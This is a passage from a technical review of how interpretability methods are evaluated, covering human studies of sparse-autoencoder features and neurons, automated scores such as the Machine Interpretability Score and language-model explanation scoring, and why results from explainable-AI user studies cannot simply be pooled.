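The table below also includes three more studies. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) used the yes/maybe/no protocol on image models. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, tested a new format for describing features. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, asked people to check the words attached to features.

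The columns come from Borowski's 2021 table, but I left out two that would have the same entry in every row. All six studies concern intermediate features, and none measured trust or participants' confidence in their own answers.

| Study | Methods | Helpful? | Data | Task | Participants | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* | SAE features; baseline: raw neurons | yes, rated clearer than neurons | photographs | judge whether a feature is interpretable | the researchers, 16 lay | yes/maybe/no ratings |
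| Boggust and colleagues | structured descriptions; baseline: ordinary descriptions | as good or better for 9 of 12 features | text | write phrases that do and do not activate a feature | 24 expert | activations of the phrases |
| Chiaburu and colleagues | SAE features; no baseline | unclear | photographs of birds | name a feature, predict its activations | 21, of whom 16 counted | names, predictions |
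| Ding and colleagues | words attached to features; baseline: mismatched pairs | unclear | icons | judge words against images and concepts | 15 and 6 lay | relevance ratings, categories |
| Li and colleagues | ConceptViz, a tool for browsing features; no baseline | rated highly | text | find features for a concept | 12 students | ratings, interviews |
| Kerrigan and colleagues | SAEfarer, a tool for browsing features; no baseline | liked, with complaints | news articles | explore a classifier | 5 expert | interviews |

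### Learned features against raw neurons

The study of image models is the only one of the six in which people compared SAE features with neurons. It covers vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. For each layer, the researchers randomly selected 640 displays of SAE features and raw neurons and scored each without knowing which it was. They counted "yes" as 1, "maybe" as 0.5 and "no" as 0.

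The researchers knew the field and had an interest in the result, so they also recruited 16 students with no specialist knowledge, who each spent about two hours on the same task. Both groups rated SAE features significantly more interpretable than neurons in every layer. This agreement makes it unlikely that the researchers' expectations produced the result.

Scores were generally lower in the middle layers. The researchers found that some features there responded to the narrow space between two objects or to vanishing points, where parallel lines seem to meet. Someone who never thinks of vanishing points would answer "no" to such a feature even if it responded to them consistently, so the rating depends on the judge's imagination as well as on the feature.

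Whether people can interpret a feature also depends on how it is displayed. The researchers found that whole images were often uninformative for early layers, where a feature may respond to a single patch. For example, one feature detects L-shaped corners, but only when the corner fits inside one patch. Nobody could see this from full photographs, so the researchers also showed the most active patches.

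There is no correct answer to check even a confident "yes" against, just as there was none for the names that Zhou's crowd workers gave to units. This problem affects both kinds of display, so the comparison with neurons is still informative. It shows that SAE features look more coherent than neurons at their extremes, but it doesn't show that people could predict them better.

### Writing text that activates a feature

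Boggust and colleagues used a stricter test, in which participants had to write their own examples. The features came from an SAE with 24,576 features, trained on GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, one layer at a time. The participants were 24 AI experts from the researchers' own organisation. For each of six features, they read a description and wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss that should not.

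Half of the descriptions were ordinary sentences written by a language model. The others were "semantic regexes", short formulas built from exact strings, word forms and categories. For example, the formula

[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]

describes a feature that activates on any time followed by the exact string "p.m.".

The score was the highest activation among the three matching phrases minus the activation of the near miss:

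Score = max(a₁, a₂, a₃) − a_near miss

People who understand where the feature's range ends score high, while those with only a vague idea of the feature get a low or even negative score, because the near miss activates the feature too. A vague idea was often enough in Borowski's task, where participants chose between two extreme photographs.

Average scores with the formulas were at least as high as with ordinary descriptions for nine of the 12 features. This is only weak evidence that the formulas are better, because if the two formats were equally good and never tied, the formulas would still score higher on nine or more features about 7% of the time. Only about six people wrote phrases for each version of each description. Boggust and colleagues present the study as a source of qualitative insight, not as a precise measurement.

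One feature activates on variants of the phrase "expected to". Its ordinary description added that the phrase often indicates "anticipation or prediction regarding future events or outcomes". One participant relied on this detail and wrote, as a near miss, a sentence about someone who did not know what the phrase "expected to" meant. The sentence activated the feature strongly, because the feature responds to the words even when nobody is anticipating anything. Another participant read a description of the "p.m." feature as covering any time in the evening and left out "p.m.".

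Brevity could also make a description less useful. A feature for days of the week responds most strongly when the day is part of a full sentence. The formula gave only the category, so many participants wrote single words such as "Monday", which barely activated the feature. The ordinary description mentioned "specific events", which led people to write longer phrases that activated the feature more strongly.

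The study had no condition without a description, and it is hard to see what participants could have written in one. Participants also saw no example texts for the features they were judging. A more useful baseline would have shown them the texts that activated each feature most strongly. These might help people more than either kind of description, just as photographs helped Borowski's participants more than synthetic images.

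The results are also weak evidence about typical features. Boggust and colleagues chose 12 features that already had two accurate descriptions, so that they could compare formats. People would probably do worse with a random feature and a language model's unchecked description of it.

### Branches and water

Chiaburu and colleagues tested two features of an SAE trained on photographs of birds, one for bare tree branches and one for water. Participants saw five photographs that strongly activate a feature, each divided into 16 squares marked with low, medium or high activation. They described what the feature responds to and then predicted the activation of every square in ten new photographs, five that strongly activate the feature and five chosen at random.

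The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations, which is 1 for perfectly proportional predictions and averages 0 for random ones. Participants averaged 0.51 on branches and 0.63 on water, clearly better than random but far from perfect, even though most had correctly identified what the features respond to.

One participant's comment suggests a reason. On the water feature, this person could tell low activation from medium, but not medium from high. Knowing that a feature responds to water isn't enough to predict whether it will respond more strongly to a calm lake or to small waves. Zimmermann and colleagues found a similar limit when they tested people on less extreme photographs.

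The averages probably overstate how well people did, because the researchers excluded five of the 21 participants whose descriptions were missing or very vague, such as "an object part", for both features. Excluding them makes sense for testing whether good descriptions lead to good predictions, but a measure of how comprehensible the features are should include people who found them incomprehensible. The remaining participants' results also varied a great deal, with a standard deviation of 0.31 on the water feature.

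The study had no group that made predictions without seeing the examples. Someone shown a photograph of a bird might guess that the feature concerns the background and beat random answers without any explanation. Participants did not judge raw neurons, so the experiment can't show whether the SAE made prediction easier. It tested only two of the SAE's more than 12,000 features, both easy to name, so it also can't show how people would do on the others.

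### Judging the words instead of the feature

Ding and colleagues studied how image models recognise abstract concepts, such as "angry", in simple icons. They suspected that the models recognise these concepts by first detecting concrete things, such as fire or a frowning face. To find these intermediate steps, they used transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to reproduce the computation of part of a layer instead of its activations.

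The researchers attached words to each transcoder feature automatically. A language model listed the things visible in each icon, and each feature received the words whose presence best matched its activations. For each icon, they then removed words for things the icon did not contain.

In the first human study, 15 people checked the lists for the icons. They rated the match between an icon and its abstract concept at 3.86 out of 5, compared with 1.85 for random pairs. On average, they marked 0.68 of the ten words listed for an icon as not visible, compared with 8.36 for random lists. The lists were therefore mostly accurate, but this study did not involve the model's features.

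In the second study, six people judged words from features that contributed strongly to the model's recognition of a concept. Three of them judged each item, without knowing which items were controls. Where a majority agreed, 74.6% of the words had a specific relation to the concept, such as fire to anger, compared with 22.9% of words paired with the wrong concept.

This large difference supports the researchers' account of how the words relate to the concepts, but it is weaker evidence that the words describe the features. All the candidate words came from icons of the concept, and the method kept only words for things in the icon, so a word picked at random from the same list would often have seemed relevant too. Such random words would have been a better control because they would show whether matching words to the feature's activations added anything. Participants never saw those activations,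 so they could have judged a word relevant to the concept even if it was entirely wrong for the feature.

### Tools that people like

The other two studies evaluated software for exploring features. Li and colleagues had 12 computer science students use ConceptViz to find the feature most relevant to "negative emotions" and then explore a topic of their choice. The students rated ten statements about the tool on a five-point scale. Average ratings ranged from 4.33, for how easy it was to learn, to 4.67, for whether they would use it again. They gave an average of 4.42 to a statement that one of its displays helped them understand what features mean.

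The study did not compare the tool with another tool or with a plain list of top texts, and the published results omit the number of students who found a suitable feature. High ratings are easy to get from volunteers who have just spent over an hour with a new tool and its developers. It is also not obvious why ratings of feature displays would be a better guide to understanding than the ratings in Hase and Bansal's study.

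Kerrigan and colleagues interviewed participants instead of collecting ratings, which revealed more about where people struggle to understand. Five PhD students who worked on interpretability each spent 30 minutes of a two-hour session exploring a news classifier with the SAEfarer tool. They liked being able to rank features by the classifier's mistakes, but they often wanted to read the whole article because the tool showed only a few words around each activation.

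The text missing from a snippet can affect a feature's activation, so a participant who copied the snippet into the tool's test box could get a different result from the one on display. Some features also had no clear meaning, or did not respond to test sentences as participants expected. One participant thought the quality of the SAE would limit what anybody could do with the tool. A usability questionnaire would probably have missed these problems, but five interviews are too few to show how common they are.

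### Are neurons understandable after all?

By 2026, some researchers had begun to question the move from neurons to SAE features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons in a language model's MLP layers, the parts of the network between its attention steps, form as sparse a basis as SAE features, meaning that researchers can trace a behaviour through the model with similarly few of either. Testing this needs no human judges, because the result doesn't depend on anyone understanding the components. The finding removes one argument for SAEs, but a short list of neurons is useful to readers only if they can understand what the neurons represent.

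Neurons could have clear meanings even if people rate them as confusing. Suppose a neuron responds to citations in one text and to recipes in another. It never contributes both concepts at once, so someone who knows the text can tell which one applies. But a rater who is shown the top texts side by side sees a mix of citations and recipes, and rates the neuron as confusing. A neuron with one meaning when positive and another when negative also looks confusing unless the display separates the two.

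The blind ratings of image models do not settle how MLP neurons compare with SAE features in language models. The SAEs in that study were trained on the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to, so its "raw neurons" were probably single entries in this list, not the MLP neurons that Arora and colleagues studied. A fairer test, which none of the six studies ran, would mix MLP neurons with SAE features from the same language model, show positive and negative activations separately, and have blind participants predict both kinds of activation on new texts.

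### No longer rare, but small

One of the 15 studies in Borowski's table examined intermediate features. Half a dozen such studies from 2025 and 2026 are now easy to find, though they may still be a small share of the work on SAEs. Chiaburu and colleagues observe that researchers who apply SAEs to images very often skip user studies and report only technical measures, such as reconstruction error.

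The studies are also small. The six recruited 99 people in total, not counting researchers who rated their own features, while Zimmermann and colleagues had more than 1,900 in their comparison of nine image networks. Only Boggust's and Chiaburu's studies scored participants against a feature's actual activations. Those two studies covered 14 features in total, compared with 767 units in Zimmermann's experiment, and only one of the two involved a language model, which was already six years old.

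## Automated scores used in place of human judges

A single SAE can have tens of thousands of features. Having people judge them all would be too slow and expensive, so researchers have built programs that estimate how well people would do, or that do the judging themselves.

The 2023 comparison of nine image networks cost at least $12,000 to test 767 units with human participants. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel estimated that testing all 70 million units of 835 networks in the same way would cost more than a billion dollars. Even at about $3.60 per unit, the price implied by the 2023 paper's estimate for GoogLeNet, the total would be about $250 million.

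### From two photographs to a score

Their alternative, the Machine Interpretability Score (MIS), automates Borowski's task. A participant can choose between the two new photographs by judging which looks more like the strongly activating (positive) references and less like the weakly activating (negative) ones. The MIS makes this comparison numerically.

DreamSim, a model of how similar two images look to people, first compares each new photograph with every reference. Let s(q, E) be the average similarity of photograph q to a set of references E. For the strongly activating photograph q₊ and the weakly activating one q₋, the program calculates

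Δ₊ = s(q₊, E₊) − s(q₊, E₋)

Δ₋ = s(q₋, E₊) − s(q₋, E₋)

p = σ(α(Δ₊ − Δ₋))

The sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts any number into a probability, here the probability p of choosing correctly. The MIS is the average of p over 20 trials with different photographs.

Zimmermann and colleagues give α, the only free parameter, as 0.16, but multiplying Δ₊ − Δ₋ by 0.16 cannot produce their results. DreamSim's similarities lie between −1 and 1, so Δ₊ − Δ₋ is at most 4 and p would never exceed 0.66, yet some units score 0.99. The results make sense if the program divides by 0.16 instead. The following example does this with invented similarities for a unit that responds to dog fur.

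| New photograph | Similarity to positive references | Similarity to negative references | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog (activates the unit strongly) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Bus (activates it weakly) | 0.27 | 0.32 | −0.05 |

Here Δ₊ − Δ₋ is 0.30. Dividing by 0.16 gives 1.875, and the sigmoid turns this into a probability of 0.87. If the second photograph showed a cat, with similarities of 0.45 and 0.27, the difference would shrink to 0.07 and the probability to 0.61.

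The score depends on human data, although no person takes part in these calculations. DreamSim's developers trained it on people's judgements of similarity. Zimmermann and colleagues set α using 5% of the units in IMI, the dataset of human answers they had released in 2023.

### How well the score predicts people's results

The MIS had a correlation of 0.98 with people's accuracy when averaged over each network's units, and 0.80 for single units. The single-unit correlation is lower partly because only about 30 people judged each unit. If the true accuracy on a unit is 80%, a group of 30 could easily get 73% or 87% by chance. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that, with this much noise, even a perfect automated score would reach a correlation of only 0.82.

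They also used MIS to predict which units people would find easy or hard before collecting any answers. From the untested units of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, they picked the 42 with the highest MIS and the 42 with the lowest in each network, then had 236 Mechanical Turk workers do the usual task. Workers did significantly better on the high-MIS units than on random ones, and significantly worse on the low-MIS units. The correlation in the new data was 0.85, but this isn't comparable with the earlier 0.80, because choosing only extreme units tends to raise a correlation.

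The MIS relies on DreamSim, which measures how alike pictures look and has no information about what a unit responds to. If overall resemblance predicts people's accuracy almost as well as the noise allows, people may be succeeding mostly by matching scenes, as with the dog and the bus. This isn't proof, since people could find the same units easy for a different reason. But a high MIS is not evidence that anyone knows which part of the picture activates the unit.

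### Seventy million units

Zimmermann and colleagues used the MIS to score every unit outside the first and last layers of the 835 networks. The average score per network ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. Networks that classified images more accurately tended to have lower averages. The correlation is −0.54 in the paper's figure and −0.5 in its text, so accuracy accounts for less than a third of the variation in averages. Much of the difference between networks came from their lowest-scoring units, and some networks had a separate group of units that scored only slightly above chance.

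A similar pattern appeared when Zimmermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from scratch. The network's average MIS was above chance before training, jumped to about 0.93 after the first pass through the data, then declined over the remaining 99 passes while accuracy improved. They suggest that the network first learns simple detectors, such as colour detectors, and later replaces them with more complex ones. This is plausible, but people had judged units from only nine of the 835 networks, so the result depends on the MIS being equally accurate for the rest.

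An exploratory comparison of SAE features with the original units of an image model found no systematic difference. But in the blind ratings of vision transformers, people found SAE features clearer than raw neurons in every layer. The two comparisons used different networks and measured different things, and a feature can have a recognisable theme without making whole photographs easier to match.

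### One language model describes, another predicts

For language models, the usual approach begins with a description in words. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, applied it to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL in three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads texts that strongly activate a neuron, with the activation of each token, and writes a short description.
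2. GPT-4 reads only the description and predicts the neuron's activation on each token of other texts.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

The second step is forward simulation with a language model as the participant. OpenAI reports in its summary of the work that the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly, though more than 1,000 scored at least 0.8. Human contractors wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did. Bills and colleagues also checked that people preferred higher-scoring descriptions, according to Atkinson and Feucht's course notes, *Automated Interpretability* (2024). This is reassuring, but people's preferences are a weak guide to what helps them understand.

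Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of the descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. When a sentence contained something that fitted a neuron's description, the neuron activated 64% of the time (precision). When a neuron activated, the text fitted its description only 50% of the time (recall). One neuron with the description "days of the week" activated for a sentence about Wednesday and one about Philadelphia, but not for one about Thursday.

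Such descriptions can score well because of how the scoring texts are chosen. For each neuron, GPT-4 predicted its activations on five texts that activate it strongly and five random ones. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". If one text in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random texts does is only about 0.5%, so the error will almost never affect the score.

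Among these 300 descriptions, the score had a correlation of −0.1 with a combined measure of precision and recall, so a description with a score of 0.95 is not a safer choice than one with 0.8. All 300 had high scores, however, and the score might still distinguish them from poor descriptions.

Huang and colleagues then tested whether the neurons affect the model's output as their descriptions suggest. If a neuron represents the year in the prompt "The year after 2023 is", replacing its activation with the value it has for another year should change the answer. They found little or no evidence of such effects.

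### Cheaper tests and their shortcuts

Later methods ask a language model yes-or-no questions instead of having it predict exact activations. In "detection", the model reads a description and judges whether a text activates the feature. In "fuzzing", some tokens in the text are already marked, and the model judges whether they fit the description. The research group EleutherAI treats a description as a classifier, which shows whether it is too broad or too narrow. If a feature activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", the description "the word stop" is too broad and will have low precision, while "stop after don't" is too narrow and will have low recall.

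These tests still can't show that a feature reflects something the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the idea of the randomisation check to SAEs, training them on Pythia language models and on copies with random weights. Fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped for the largest model, which has 6.9 billion parameters, but were better separated for small models. Features from random networks tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens, which makes them easy to describe even though the network has learned nothing.

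A scorer can also do well on some test items without reading the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined stored fuzzing tests for 500 SAE features on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring such features. Most activating examples were 17-token snippets with the strongest activation on the middle token. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked scored 97.9%, while language models that had read the descriptions scored 83.8%. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the software's code. If the non-activating examples had marks in random places, the rule would score 88.0%, which is not clearly better than the language models. But a rule that only counts the marks, regardless of their positions, scored 96.9%.

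The language models may not have used these shortcuts. They rarely followed the middle-token cue in the 16 items per model where it pointed to the wrong answer, though Chen could not rule out that they used the number of marks. In a test with 49 features and one scoring model, Chen also found no clear evidence that the position cue changes which features rank highest. A score of 84% is still hard to interpret, because a rule that ignores the description can score higher.

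Chen's solution is to report the best such rule beside every score and to compare real descriptions with shuffled ones. On texts cut at random positions, the description clearly affected the scoring model's predictions. Their correlation with the actual activations was 0.331 with the right description and 0.013 with shuffled ones.

### People and models on the same task

Another way to validate a language model as a judge is to give people the same task. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) adapts the intruder test from topic models, which requires no descriptions of features. The judge sees five short texts, four of which activate a feature, and has to find the one that doesn't. Guessing would give 20% accuracy. On 56 features from a small language model, human accuracy averaged 65% and had a correlation of 0.85 with the accuracy of Claude 3.5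 Sonnet. Two people who judged a smaller set of features had a correlation of 0.87 with each other, so Claude agreed with people about as well as they agreed among themselves. However, the human judges were the researchers, who know what SAE features tend to look like.

Paulo and Belrose also tried a text version of MIS, which compares whole texts with a small sentence-similarity model. Its correlation with the human results was only 0.48. They suspect that it gives too little weight to the token that activates the feature. For example, if a feature responds to the word "half", two recipes and a football report may all activate it, but only the recipes are similar overall. Whole-image similarity may work better because the photographs that most strongly activate a unit often show similar scenes.

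For *C²R* (June 2026), Jin, Wang and colleagues asked three annotators to repeat GPT-5-mini's work on 30 SAE features. For each feature, the annotators read activating texts, wrote a description, and predicted which of 15 new texts would activate it. Their predictions matched the model's 97.3% of the time on average, but the correlation between human and model scores averaged only 0.74, ranging from 0.63 to 0.86.

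The match rate counts individual answers, while the correlation depends on differences between features' scores, which were small. The SAEs in the study scored about 92% on average, or roughly 14 correct answers out of 15. Suppose the model gets all 15 right on eight features, 14 on ten features and 13 on the other twelve, and an annotator gives the same answer in 438 of the 450 cases (97.3%). The 12 disagreements fall on 12 different features, four in each group, and each changes that feature's score by one. If they lower four of the perfect scores and, in each of the other two groups, raise two scores and lower two, the correlation is 0.72.

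Many of the answers were also easy. In one example from Jin and colleagues, the description concerns round shapes, and only five of the 15 texts clearly mention one. A person and a model will both reject a text about Facebook without deciding where the feature's range ends. The result supports using GPT-5-mini to estimate an SAE's average score, but gives weaker support for using the model to choose the more understandable of two features. With 30 features, a correlation of 0.74 has a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 0.87.

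Chiaburu and colleagues gave a language model captions of the photographs from their experiment on branches and water. The model described both features and predicted their activations better than the human participants did. The researchers take the results as a sign that the automated method captures the quality of features much as people do. But when a model succeeds where people struggle, its score will overstate how understandable the feature is to people. Two features are too few to show how often this happens.

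### SemanticLens and a conflicting result

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) score image units in several ways in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*. SemanticLens collects the image patches that activate a unit most and passes each through a model such as CLIP, which turns images and text into lists of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings. SemanticLens then averages the patches' lists to represent the unit, so a user can search for units by typing a phrase such as "palm tree".

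"Clarity" is the average similarity between pairs of a unit's patches. "Polysemanticity" measures whether a unit has several meanings. The program divides the patches into two groups and subtracts the similarity between the groups from 1. For example, if a unit responds to cats and cars and the two groups have a similarity of 0.2, its polysemanticity is 0.8. Two further measures give the similarity of a pair of units and the redundancy of a whole set.

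More than 218 Mechanical Turk workers took part in separate studies of clarity, polysemanticity and similarity. The correlations between the automated measures and the workers' judgements were above 0.74. In another task, which was to find the odd one out among three concepts, the measures often did better than the workers. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that such measures can be more reliable than people, but point out that these workers have a financial reason to hurry. Careful participants might have done better.

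SemanticLens and the MIS both agree fairly well with human judgements, but they gave conflicting results on whether networks become more interpretable with more training and higher accuracy. Dreyer and colleagues found that a more extensively trained and more accurate ResNet-50 had clearer units than an older version, and that smaller, less accurate convolutional networks tended to be less interpretable. With the MIS, more accurate networks scored lower on average, and a ResNet-50's score fell over most of its training. Dreyer and colleagues compared only a few networks, cropped the images to the relevant patches, and studied the layer just before the output, where units may become more specific to one class. Any of these differences could explain the conflict, so neither result safely supports a general claim about accurate networks.

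### What a score can certify

At best, these comparisons show that a program reproduces people's results on a particular task, for the kinds of units that people have judged. The MIS has the same limits as Borowski's task. If participants can tell a unit's extremes apart without knowing how it responds to ordinary photographs, a program that predicts their success can't show that they lack this knowledge.

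A high score also doesn't show that an explanation helps anyone. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, defines an explanation's utility as

P(correct prediction with explanation) − P(correct prediction without explanation)

where the predictions are people's. A language model's accuracy with a description is at most a substitute for the first term. If a description raises people's accuracy from 88% to 90%, it is much less useful than one that raises it from 50% to 80%, although the first would win on the usual score. The review has a separate measure for debugging, the increase in the share of errors that people manage to fix, and no score for single units measures this.

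Predicting activations also doesn't show that an explanation is true of the model. Huang's experiments on neurons show that a description can predict activations without identifying a cause of the model's behaviour, and Heap's on random networks show that it can do so without identifying anything the model learned. Tests of truth can't replace tests on people either, since Colin and colleagues found that more faithful heatmaps were not more useful.

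The difference between a score and the understanding it estimates matters more once researchers start to optimise the score. Zimmermann and colleagues hope to train networks for a higher MIS. Bills and colleagues have already tried something similar by adjusting directions in one layer of GPT-2 XL so that GPT-4 could explain them better. According to Atkinson and Feucht, the average score rose from 0.147 for the layer's neurons to 0.718 for the new directions. The new directions may be easier to understand, but the optimisation would also favour any that score well only because of a weakness in the score, such as its failure to penalise descriptions that are too broad. The score's agreement with people on ordinary neurons can't show which happened, so researchers would need to test people again on the optimised directions.

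## Why results from different studies cannot be pooled

LIME, with its variant SP-LIME, appears in seven of the fifteen studies that Borowski and colleagues tabulated, more than any other method. The table's answer to whether the explanations helped is "yes" for three of the seven, "partly" for two and "unclear" for two. The seven studies asked different questions, so these counts do not show that LIME usually helps.

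### LIME in seven studies

| Study | Verdict | Question the study could answer | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and Biessmann | yes | Do highlighted words help people label texts quickly and correctly? | random highlights, none |
| Kumarakulasinghe and colleagues | yes | Are experts satisfied with LIME, and do their feature rankings match it? | nothing listed |
| Ribeiro and colleagues | yes | Do students who may decline to answer predict the model correctly? | no explanation |
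| Hase and Bansal | partly | Do students who must answer predict the model better than before? | the same examples, unexplained |
| Dieber and Kirrane | partly | Can people interpret LIME's output? | nothing listed |
| Jeyakumar and colleagues | unclear | Which of two explanations do people prefer? | other methods |
| Ramamurthy and colleagues | unclear | Which explanation lets people predict the model best? | other methods |

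An "unclear" here is not a weak "yes", because a comparison between methods can't show that any of them helps.

Each verdict also covers a whole study, not LIME alone. Ribeiro's study mainly tested Anchors, and Schmidt and Biessmann's workers did better with COVAR than with LIME. Hase and Bansal's verdict of "partly" covers five methods, of which LIME alone gave a gain of 11 points on income data and one point on film reviews.

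The LIME explanations shown to participants also differed between studies. Schmidt and Biessmann's workers saw only three highlighted words. Hase and Bansal showed five features with their weights, the linear model's intercept, the sum of the weights and the predicted output. They recruited students with relevant training because the explanations relied on such quantities.

The two most similar studies in the table are Ribeiro's and Hase and Bansal's. Both tested LIME on the same income data with students who had relevant training, and Hase and Bansal took their data processing and network architecture from Ribeiro's paper. LIME raised accuracy by 13 points in Ribeiro's study (from 55% to 68% of the cases students answered) and by 11 points in Hase and Bansal's (from about 71%), which looks like a successful replication.

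However, Ribeiro's students could choose "I don't know", and they answered 80% of the cases without explanations and 89% with LIME. To compare the studies, one has to assume how they would have answered the other cases, and the ranking of LIME and Anchors depends on that assumption. If they had tossed a coin, they would have been right about 54% of the time without explanations, 66% with LIME and 72% with Anchors. Anchors would then have helped more than LIME, the reverse of Hase and Bansal's result. If every "I don't know" counts as wrong, they were right 61% of the time with LIME and 43% with Anchors.

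### Seven sources of difference

Studies differ in what the explanation describes, which may be a single output, a whole model or a hidden unit, and in the task they set. Schmidt and Biessmann's workers tried to identify the true label, while Hase and Bansal's students tried to predict the model's output, so whenever the model erred, the right answer in one study would have been wrong in the other.

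Chance accuracy ranges from 11% when participants choose among nine book categories to 50% when they choose between two options, and participants can score much higher than chance with a simple strategy. In Alqaraawi's study, someone who always answered "yes" would have scored 71%. Studies also use different baselines, ranging from no explanation to a strong rival method.

Differences between participants are hard to separate from differences in sample size. *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications* (Kim, Maathuis and Sent, 2024) reviews 73 papers describing 77 user studies. The 26 studies with professionals who would use the system had 24 participants on average, while the 33 studies with people who would never use it had 165. Even if an explanation helps both groups equally, the studies with professionals will find significant effects less often.

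The remaining two sources are the difficulty of the test items and the outcome measured, which may be accuracy, time in seconds, bits per second or a rating. Studies usually differ in several of these ways at once. Even if each of the seven sources had only two settings, there would be 128 combinations, and fifteen studies could cover at most fifteen of them. When two studies disagree, there is usually no third study that differs from one of them in only one way and could show the cause.

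### A gain of 32 points and a gain of 4

In Borowski's first experiment, participants chose between two photographs from opposite extremes of a unit's activations. They scored close to 50% without reference images and 82% with feature visualizations. In Hase and Bansal's study, the network had misclassified half of the film reviews. The prototype and composite methods each raised participants' accuracy on these reviews from about 63% to 67%, but neither gain was statistically significant.

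The table compares the two results in four ways. The last row assumes that participants differ only by chance, with 45 trials each in the first study and 16 in the second.

| Measure | 50% to 82% | 63% to 67% |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in percentage points | 32 | 4 |
| Second score divided by first | 1.64 | 1.06 |
| Share of the possible gain | 64% | 11% |
| Standardised difference | 4.8 | 0.3 |

The first explanation looks far better on every measure, but the choice of items could account for much of the difference. A common model of two-way choices assumes that people compare two noisy impressions:

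P(correct) = Φ(d)

Here d is the difference between the two options relative to the noise in the person's impressions, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A score of 82% corresponds to a d of about 0.92. If the experimenter picks photographs whose activations are a fifth as far apart, and d shrinks in proportion, then d falls to 0.18 and the score falls to 57%. The gain over chance is 7 points instead of 32, although the participant understands the unit equally well. Real participants may not follow this model exactly, but Zimmermann and colleagues found that accuracy with feature visualizations fell almost to chance on less extreme photographs.

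The gain of 4 points also depends on which items the study uses. Suppose students correctly predict the network's output for 90% of the reviews it gets right, both before and after seeing the explanations. For the reviews it gets wrong, their accuracy rises from 36% to 44%. On balanced items, where the network is right half the time, their overall accuracy rises from 63% to 67%. On an ordinary sample, where the network is right 81% of the time, the same students would score higher but gain less, going from about 80% to 81%, even though they had learned the same thing.

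### What standardising does

In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone used Hedges' g, the standardised measure from Haag's meta-analysis, to combine 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. They chose it for the same reason they gave in their earlier meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024): it has no units, so it allows comparison across different metrics.

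Although g has no units, it still depends on the study's design, because it divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which the design also affects. If participants again differ only by chance, then in the example of a rise from 63% to 67%, 16 questions each give a standard deviation of about 12 points and a g of 0.34. With 64 questions each, the standard deviation is 6 points and g is 0.67, so the explanation appears twice as effective because the test was longer. In practice, people also differ in ability, which weakens the effect of test length. But it also means that a group of students with similar abilities will produce a larger g than a mixed group with the same average gain.

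Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that gains in speed, accuracy and creative quality are not equivalent for practical decisions, even after standardising. In their comparison of people working with AI and people working alone, about 93% of the variation in results comes from real differences between experiments rather than sampling error. The average of 0.53 is therefore a poor guide to the result of any particular experiment.

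Vaccaro and colleagues also found that AI improved people's performance more in experiments where it gave an explanation (p = .002). This result compares different experiments, and those with explanations may also have used better models or easier tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that such associations do not establish causes. In Haag's meta-analysis, the benefit of adding an explanation to AI support was only 0.09. That estimate is more relevant to the effect of explanations because it combines comparisons between people who received them and people who did not. Pooling is more defensible when studies share a question and a baseline, although the average still hides differences between tasks.

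### Why counting studies misleads

Counting positive and negative studies avoids standardising their results but ignores the size and precision of each one. If twenty studies each tested an explanation with a true standardised effect of 0.34, with 30 people per group, only about five would reach p < .05. A reader could conclude from that count that explanations rarely work, although every explanation in the example does. With 100 people per group, about two thirds of the studies would be positive, even though the explanations had not changed.

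It can also err in the other direction, because a study without a comparison group can count as a "yes" if its participants were satisfied, and a study that tests many methods has many chances of a positive result.

Some of the studies in Kim and colleagues' review that compared an explanation with none found a benefit, and some did not. Others found one only on certain measures, for certain users or with certain types of explanation. Kim and colleagues conclude that there is no straightforward answer to whether explanations are beneficial in general. Counting the studies for and against would mean classifying each mixed result as one or the other, which would hide the conditions under which explanations helped.

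### Shared questionnaires

Kim and colleagues want researchers to agree on what to measure and how. In the 77 studies, they found 30 components of a good explanation, including whether it was satisfying, whether it made the system seem honest and whether it reduced mental effort. Only two of the 30, task performance and the discovery of new insights, concern results. Studies measured trust in the system most often (46 of 77) and task performance much less often (20), but the search terms included "trust" and "understandable", which favours studies of those topics. The review also excluded explanations of image models, so it does not cover most of the heatmap studies.

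Only 19 of the 73 papers used a questionnaire or other framework that appeared in at least one other paper, and some of those used different versions of the same questionnaire. Four papers used a nine-item scale for satisfaction with explanations, but none used it in its original form. Two kept eight items, one kept five, and one did not report which items it used. The original scale has three answer options, but at least two of the papers used five and another used seven.

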